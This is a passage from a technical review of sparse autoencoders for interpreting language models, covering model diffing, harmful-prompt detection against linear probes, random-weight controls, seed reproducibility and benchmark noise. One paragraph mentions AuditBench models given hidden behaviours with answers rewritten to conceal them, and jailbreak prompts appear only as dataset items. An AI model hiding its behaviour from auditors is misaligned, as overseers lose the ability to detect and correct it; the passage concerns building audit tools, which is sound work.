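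$$\beta_j=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's β is about 0 for a concept found only in the chat model and about 1 for a shared concept. The same calculation identifies shrinkage when applied to the reconstruction error and decoupling when applied to the reconstruction.

BatchTopK removes most of the problem. It does not directly penalise the lengths of the directions, and it limits how many latents can be active, so two separate latents take up two places where a shared one takes up one. Most of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test. Several also had clear meanings, such as a false statement by the user or a request for harmful instructions. One latent reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to respond mainly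 to questions about the model itself.

Minder and colleagues then added latents to the base model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how much adding the latents reduced the difference between the next-token probabilities this produced and the chat model's own. For the first few tokens of an answer, all the latents together removed 78% of the difference. Among 3,176 BatchTopK latents, the half with the highest relative norm difference removed 50% and the other half removed 6%, so the ranking identifies latents that affect behaviour.

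Over whole answers, all the latents together removed 59%, and the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct removed slightly more. A summary based only on the latents therefore leaves out much of what chat training changed. A much simpler edit, copying the chat model's activations only at the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, worked as well as the best half of the latents or slightly better. This edit doesn't provide labels, but it shows that where a change occurs can matter as much as which latent it involves.

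The experiment doesn't use a language model to compare the two models' answers, and such a comparison might well have revealed refusals and corrections of false statements. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now activates on different texts.

### Detecting harmful intent

The successes so far used latents to suggest what to investigate. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tested whether latents could detect a concept chosen in advance, in this case a user's harmful intent. They compared the latents with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all of an activation's entries, using weights learned from labelled examples.

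The training set had 4,046 prompts for the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text with an innocent instruction, such as to count its words. The 3,850 final test prompts came from other datasets and used new jailbreaks and innocent instructions.

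They expected a classifier with only a few latents to do better than the linear probe on the new prompts, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns, but it did worse. The linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A single latent did much worse, even on the training set. About twenty latents fit the training set and did well on similar prompts, but they lost more accuracy on the new ones than the linear probe did. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap.

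The SAE itself discards some of the necessary information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored lower than one trained on the original activation, by 0.002 on similar prompts and by 0.048 on the new ones.

Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might fail this test, because the test measures whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts, not whether latents represent concepts well. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about SAEs in general. But for someone who has labelled examples and wants to detect harmful prompts, the result still favours the linear probe, which also takes less compute.

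### Ordinary probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, broadened the comparison to 113 classification tasks, such as predicting whether a name belongs to a basketball player, a sentence is grammatical or a headline ran on the front page. They used five ordinary types of classifier for the baseline and trained the SAE classifiers on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes.

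The comparison used separate validation data to choose the best method for each task, first without the SAE classifiers and then with them, to avoid favouring the side with more attempts. An SAE classifier was chosen in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding the SAE classifiers slightly lowered the average test score. They also brought no meaningful average gain when training data was scarce or classes were unequal in size, and they did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

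A detector can fail on new text. For example, one latent identified the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French translations because it never activated on the French phrase.

The strength of the baseline also changed the conclusion. When both sides used only the last token of each text, SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of the datasets. They won on 19.6% when they could use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text and the baseline still had only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the baseline a learned way to combine tokens, and the SAE share fell to 8.7%. This suggests that the SAE classifiers' advantage at 19.6% came largely from using more of the text rather than from the latents themselves.

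### Discovery and detection

Peng and colleagues propose that the results depend on whether the researcher already knows which concept to look for. The failures came when researchers used SAEs to detect a concept they had chosen or to steer a model towards it, while the successes came when they used SAEs to find which concepts go with a given outcome. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are at a disadvantage when the concept is known, because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation and because prompting is already a good way to steer. When the concept is unknown, an SAE provides a long list of candidates, which an ordinary probe does not.

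Both negative studies also test this argument, because they used latents to look for unknown faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues found that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks. They corrected the data before training the linear probe, so the best-performing method benefited from a discovery made with an SAE.

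Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults. A latent that appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences led them to many wrong labels in a standard grammar dataset. In a dataset of human and AI writing, another latent showed that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. But ordinary logistic regression also revealed the same errors in the grammar dataset, and when they ran it on other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. This is evidence against SAEs having a unique advantage in discovery, but weaker evidence than it might seem, because they had already found the faults with latents and knew what to look for when they tested the simpler method.

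The distinction also leaves out an important case, where the analyst knows the concept but has no labelled examples of it. Suppose a classifier guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. An analyst can read the descriptions of the latents it uses and switch off those that concern gender, without collecting data labelled by gender. Marks expects more of the value of interpretability to come from cases like this than from unknown problems. He concedes that in this task, deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well.

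### Sparse features against a plain reader

If SAEs are best at discovery, they should beat a language model at finding unexpected differences between two models. Peng and colleagues describe an earlier use of latents for this purpose, which found that the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 was better than the 7-billion-parameter version at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Few people would think to test for that difference, but a language model reading the same answers might also have found it.

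Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared a plain language-model method with an SAE method for finding differences between models. They judged each reported difference by whether it held on new data and how interesting and abstract it was. After they improved the plain method, it performed about as well as the SAE method and typically found more abstract differences.

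This weakens the claim that searching for unknown concepts is enough reason to prefer an SAE. It is consistent with the weaker claim that SAEs are useful for discovery, since the two methods performed comparably. More abstract findings also aren't always better. "The new model is more cautious" may be the better summary for a manager, but "the new model adds a warning after every dosage" is more useful to a developer, who can see from it what to fix.

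HypotheSAEs did beat language-model methods, so the type of task may matter. An SAE can process a very large set of labelled texts with little compute and combine weak evidence from all of them, whereas a language model has to process them in batches and may miss a pattern present in 2% of them. Comparing the answers of two models may depend less on such weak patterns. The language-model methods in the earlier comparison may also have been weaker. Running the improved reader on the HypotheSAEs datasets would help separate these explanations.

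An SAE should have the clearest advantage when a model's answers hide the relevant behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) provides models with hidden behaviours for comparing audit techniques, and its materials include instructions to rewrite answers so that they don't allude to the behaviour. Someone reading only those answers would find little, but the model's activations might still differ. The weight and activation comparisons described earlier also use the model's internals, without needing a dictionary, so an SAE would have to outperform them as well as the reader.

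A fair comparison should give every method the same prompts and the same number of guesses, and use the same language model to write the labels. The compute counted for the SAE should include its training, unless a public SAE exists. The comparison should also include a dictionary with random directions, because Korznikov and colleagues question whether trained dictionaries do better than random ones.

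## Testing whether sparse features are more than chance

A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that look meaningful even if their directions are random. To interpret an SAE's score, a reader therefore needs to compare it with the score of an SAE that has learned nothing. Researchers have planted known features in artificial data, randomised parts of the SAE or the network, retrained SAEs to see which latents reappear, and tested the benchmarks.

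### Planted features

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, each with a random direction. About 20 features were active in each sample. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and L0, then measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest latent.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. All four types then explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7 to 9%.

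The recovered features were almost all common. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for over 98%. Missing the rest therefore reduces explained variance only slightly, but it matters a great deal to someone looking for a rare behaviour.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a realistic test would be even harder, because real features are correlated and theirs were independent. But their test has more interference between features than a real model, which makes it harder in that respect. With 20 active features of strength 1 in 100 dimensions, the interference on an inactive feature has a standard deviation of √(20/100), or 0.45, so about 40 inactive features will look at least as strong as an active one. With 160 active features among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, only about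 5 will. TopK's success shows that recovery is possible despite this interference, but the failures of the other types may not carry over to larger models.

They attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK also did best on a second artificial dataset with correlated features.

### SAEs with random parts

For activations from real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions, trained on the same data:

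- **Frozen decoder:** the latents keep their random directions, and only the encoder and offsets learn.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder keeps its random weights, and only the activation thresholds and decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each latent's direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

They measure explained variance and three other scores. For interpretability, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate that latent. For probing, they choose the latent that best separates examples of a concept from other examples, and measure how accurately it classifies new ones. For editing, they replace the values of some latents on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language.

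In the paper's main comparison, random baselines score 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They score 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the baseline scores don't all come from the same baseline. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
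| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The interpretability and editing scores came from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score came from the frozen decoder. Across two Gemma layers and one Llama layer, training made a statistically significant difference to explained variance in all 30 comparisons, to probing in 21 and to editing in 20. With only three runs of each SAE, real differences in the other comparisons could easily have gone undetected.

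An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 for editing, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. One frozen baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and scored exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. On the Gemma layer in the table, the frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only about 0.05 above the score for doing nothing, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is about 0.22 above it.

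The frozen decoder scores well on probing because probing uses only the strengths of the latents, which are set by the encoder, and the encoder was still trained. The frozen encoder is therefore a better control for probing. It scored 0.64, where guessing gives 0.50, so a large random dictionary does contain some latents that track a concept by chance. Some of its latents were also readable, with about 30% scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

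### How much a soft-frozen latent can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, so the argument depends heavily on whether it is random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any soft-frozen latent is free to point exactly at a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the decoder's high scores can't come from learning meaningful directions.

The calculation is correct, but a latent doesn't have to point exactly at a feature to be useful. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f a feature perpendicular to it, both of length one. The latent can move to:

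$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This direction also has length one, keeps the required similarity of 0.8 with r, and has a similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the latent's similarity to the feature can be about thirty times what chance typically gives. Among 73,728 latents, the one that starts closest to the feature could reach a similarity of about 0.67. The random part does little harm, because it typically gives the latent a similarity of only about 0.016 with any other particular feature.

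The encoder has no such restriction, so it can also learn exactly when each latent should activate. The results for the soft-frozen SAE show that an SAE can score well with inaccurate directions, but they don't show that it can score well by chance, because a soft-frozen SAE can still learn a good deal.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The second column below is calculated from the limit, and the other columns are their results. They drew the starting directions for these tests uniformly. The frozen decoder in the earlier table instead used random directions that followed the covariance of the activations, which raised its explained variance.

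| Required similarity to the random start | Highest similarity to a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Explained variance and editing scores both fell most sharply at the last step, when the directions became fully fixed. Even a learned component of 0.31 seems to account for much of the performance on both measures. Probing scores changed little between the restricted versions, as expected, because probing does not use the decoder.

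They chose the limit of 0.8 after watching an ordinary SAE train. After 5% of training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its latents were still close to their random starting directions. They hypothesise that SAEs mainly learn to combine nearly random directions efficiently. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs.

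### SAEs trained on a random network

Another control trains the SAE as usual but randomises the network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its untrained starting weights and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Some of these copies kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the network.

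In the largest model, interpretability scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, but in the smallest models the randomised networks scored worse. In many settings, SAEs for the randomised networks also reconstructed activations about as well as SAEs for the trained model.

Even a random network can yield readable latents, because every occurrence of a word enters the network as the same vector and the residual stream carries that vector forward, so an SAE can learn a latent for the word. Heap and colleagues removed this regularity by feeding the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, and interpretability fell close to chance.

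A second measurement, the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens, did distinguish the trained networks. A latent that is active only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as latents responded to a wider range of tokens, but stayed low in randomised models. Entropy isn't a direct measure of abstraction, since a meaningless latent can also respond to many tokens. For example, the model that received random vectors had high entropy throughout.

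In a summary, a latent that reliably detects "the" gives accurate information about the text even if the network has learned nothing, but it becomes misleading when an analyst presents it as something the network learned. The result may depend on the data, because concepts in language often go with particular rare words. Heap and colleagues note that in earlier work on chess, where useful concepts needn't be rare, SAEs extracted much more from trained networks than from random ones.

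### Latents that return under a new seed

If an SAE finds the features that a network uses, a second SAE trained on the same network should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed used to generate the starting weights.

The same latent can appear at a different position in each SAE, so the latents of the two SAEs were matched one-to-one to maximise the average cosine similarity between pairs. This was done separately for the encoder and decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

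Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each shared only 30%. Across nine seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

Chance can't explain the shared latents, because in the Pythia model's 768 dimensions, a random direction's best match among 32,768 others would have a similarity of only about 0.15. Latents that appeared in both SAEs were easier to explain on average, but some that appeared in only one also had clear meanings. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with an explanation score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. An analyst who trains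 one SAE may therefore miss interpretable concepts that would have appeared with another seed.

The overlap also casts doubt on whether the best result from artificial data applies to real activations. If TopK had recovered 99.9% of the true features in Pythia, two seeds would have shared nearly all their latents. Real activations evidently differ from the artificial data in some way that affects how many features TopK recovers.

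A latent that doesn't return in another run may still be meaningful, because two SAEs may divide the same concepts differently. Gerasimov and others (2026) found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small groups of dimensions that do return. Such a group would be worth reporting even though its individual latents aren't. A latent that returns can also be wrong. The sparsity penalty favours absorption in every run, so the same general latent may fail to activate on the same words each time.

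Reproducibility also depends on the SAE's settings, so a figure from one design is weak evidence about another. Wider dictionaries and higher L0 reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents shared.

### More data, and the same starting weights

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition of a shared latent to compare SAEs trained on little data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B.

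| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner in both pairings | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, although most latents still differed. Probing accuracy also changed little with the amount of data. A developer who stops training when these scores level off could therefore have latents that more data would change.

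The second column shows why it is weak evidence when both pairings give a latent the same partner. The two latents can be each other's best available match and still respond to different things. In one ReLU pair of moderate similarity, the latent from the SAE trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from extra data. Ghosh and colleagues state that every run made the same number of weight updates and used each activation only once. With a fixed batch size, these can't both be true when one run has a hundred times as many tokens as another. If the smaller runs made fewer updates, the larger runs' longer training may explain part of the improvement.

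Shared starting weights may also raise these figures. Two of the three example pairs have the same position in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights. If two latents start in the same direction, both keep a similarity of 0.8 with it, and have nothing else in common, their similarity to each other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, almost enough to count as shared. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind used one seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, so shared starting weights may also raise the agreement between those SAEs, and a test of reproducibility would need SAEs trained with different seeds.

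### How noisy the benchmarks are

Developers usually compare SAEs on SAEBench, a public set of tests that includes interpretability, probing and editing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the tests. He scored one fixed Gemma Scope SAE five times with different seeds, so any variation came from the evaluation. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the smallest difference between two SAEs that a single run of each can establish, at the usual 95% level, is:

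$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78\times\sqrt2\times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The factor √2 accounts for noise in both scores, and 2.78 allows for estimating s from only five runs. He also followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens to see whether each score rose as the SAEs improved.

| Test | Score | Smallest reliable difference | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 | Improves |
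| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 | Improves |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Improves |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 | Improves |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 | Worsens for two of four SAEs |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.086 | Worsens for all four |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 | Worsens for all four |

SCR (spurious correlation removal) measures how far a classifier recovers when an analyst switches off the latents for a misleading attribute, as in the earlier example of gender and professions. TPP (targeted probe perturbation) removes the latents for one class and checks whether the classifier for that class gets worse while the others don't. With ten or fewer latents removed, TPP scores improved during training but were tiny. With ten removed, the score was 0.025, below the smallest reliable difference of about 0.04.

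Chanin used artificial data to confirm that SCR is flawed. He built a perfect SAE from the true features, and 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher. With 500 latents removed, the trained SAEs that had recovered the true features better tended to score lower. TPP scores at the standard setting had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the true features. He recommends against using either test.

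Noise also affects the comparison with random baselines. The frozen decoder and the trained SAE differ by 0.03 in probing, less than the 0.035 needed to establish a difference from single runs, but Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs. They scored interpretability only once, using 200 latents per SAE. Chanin's scores with 200 latents had a standard deviation of 0.010, so a difference would have to be about 0.04 to be reliable, and the gap was 0.03. The interpretability scores therefore don't show whether the trained SAE was better than the frozen decoder or equal to it.

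### Telling similar SAEs apart

Developers often need to choose between SAEs that differ in one setting. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and scored them repeatedly during training. For each of 34 scores, he measured how much of the variation came from differences between variants, between seeds, and between saved copies from the same run. Only seven scores reliably separated the variants, meaning that the variant accounted for more than a fifth of the variation.

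Four of the seven measures describe reconstruction or the share of latents that are alive. The other three are the editing score and two versions of probing on 113 datasets. Even for editing, the variant accounted for 25% of the variation and the seed for 26%. For one-latent probing on five datasets, the variant accounted for 5% and the seed for 71%, so if a developer trained each variant once, most of the differences they saw would come from the seed.

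A test might also fail to separate the variants because they are equally good. Reconstruction error ranked them in the same order every time, but that doesn't prove their latents differ in quality. The stronger evidence against a test is that its scores vary with the seed, worsen during training or rank a flawed SAE above a perfect one.

Chanin also checked which tests detect obvious damage. He shuffled an SAE's decoder, so that each latent still activated on the same tokens but had another latent's direction. He then built an SAE with random weights and the same L0. These runs used fewer datasets and latents than the full benchmark, so their scores can be compared only with one another.

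| Test | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and interpretability scores can't reveal that the decoder has been shuffled, because neither depends on the decoder. A high score on either therefore supports using a latent to find texts, but not using its direction to steer the model. The random SAE's scores provide a realistic baseline. On this probing test, an analyst could expect an accuracy of 0.74 from an SAE that had learned nothing.

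### Checks to report

Any report on sparse features should state the network, layer, text, dictionary width, L0, explained variance and share of dead latents. The further checks depend on what it claims:

| Claim | Minimum check |
|---|---|
| A latent detects a concept | Test it on new text, including examples that should activate it, and compare it with the best latent from a random SAE of the same width and L0 |
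| The network learned the concept | Repeat the analysis on the same network with randomised weights |
| The latent's direction affects the output | Compare its effect with those of random directions and of other latents, at equal strength |
| The latent is a stable unit | Train a second SAE from a different seed and report the similarity of the closest match |
| The list covers what is in the text | Add known examples of rare content and see whether the list includes them |
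| One SAE is better than another | Train each at least three times and compare the difference with the spread between runs |

To test a claim about one latent, the analyst should search the random SAE in the same way as the trained one. If the analyst picked the best of 73,728 trained latents, comparing it with an average random latent would be too weak a test. For claims based on benchmark scores, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines and reporting the gap on each measure separately.

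Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours to train each SAE on Gemma 2 2B. At that rate, training an SAE from a second seed and three frozen baselines would take about 48 hours on one processor. Someone using a downloaded SAE can shuffle its decoder or randomise its weights without any training, adjusting the activation threshold to keep L0 the same. Checking whether the same latents appear again still requires a second SAE trained on the same layer from a different seed.
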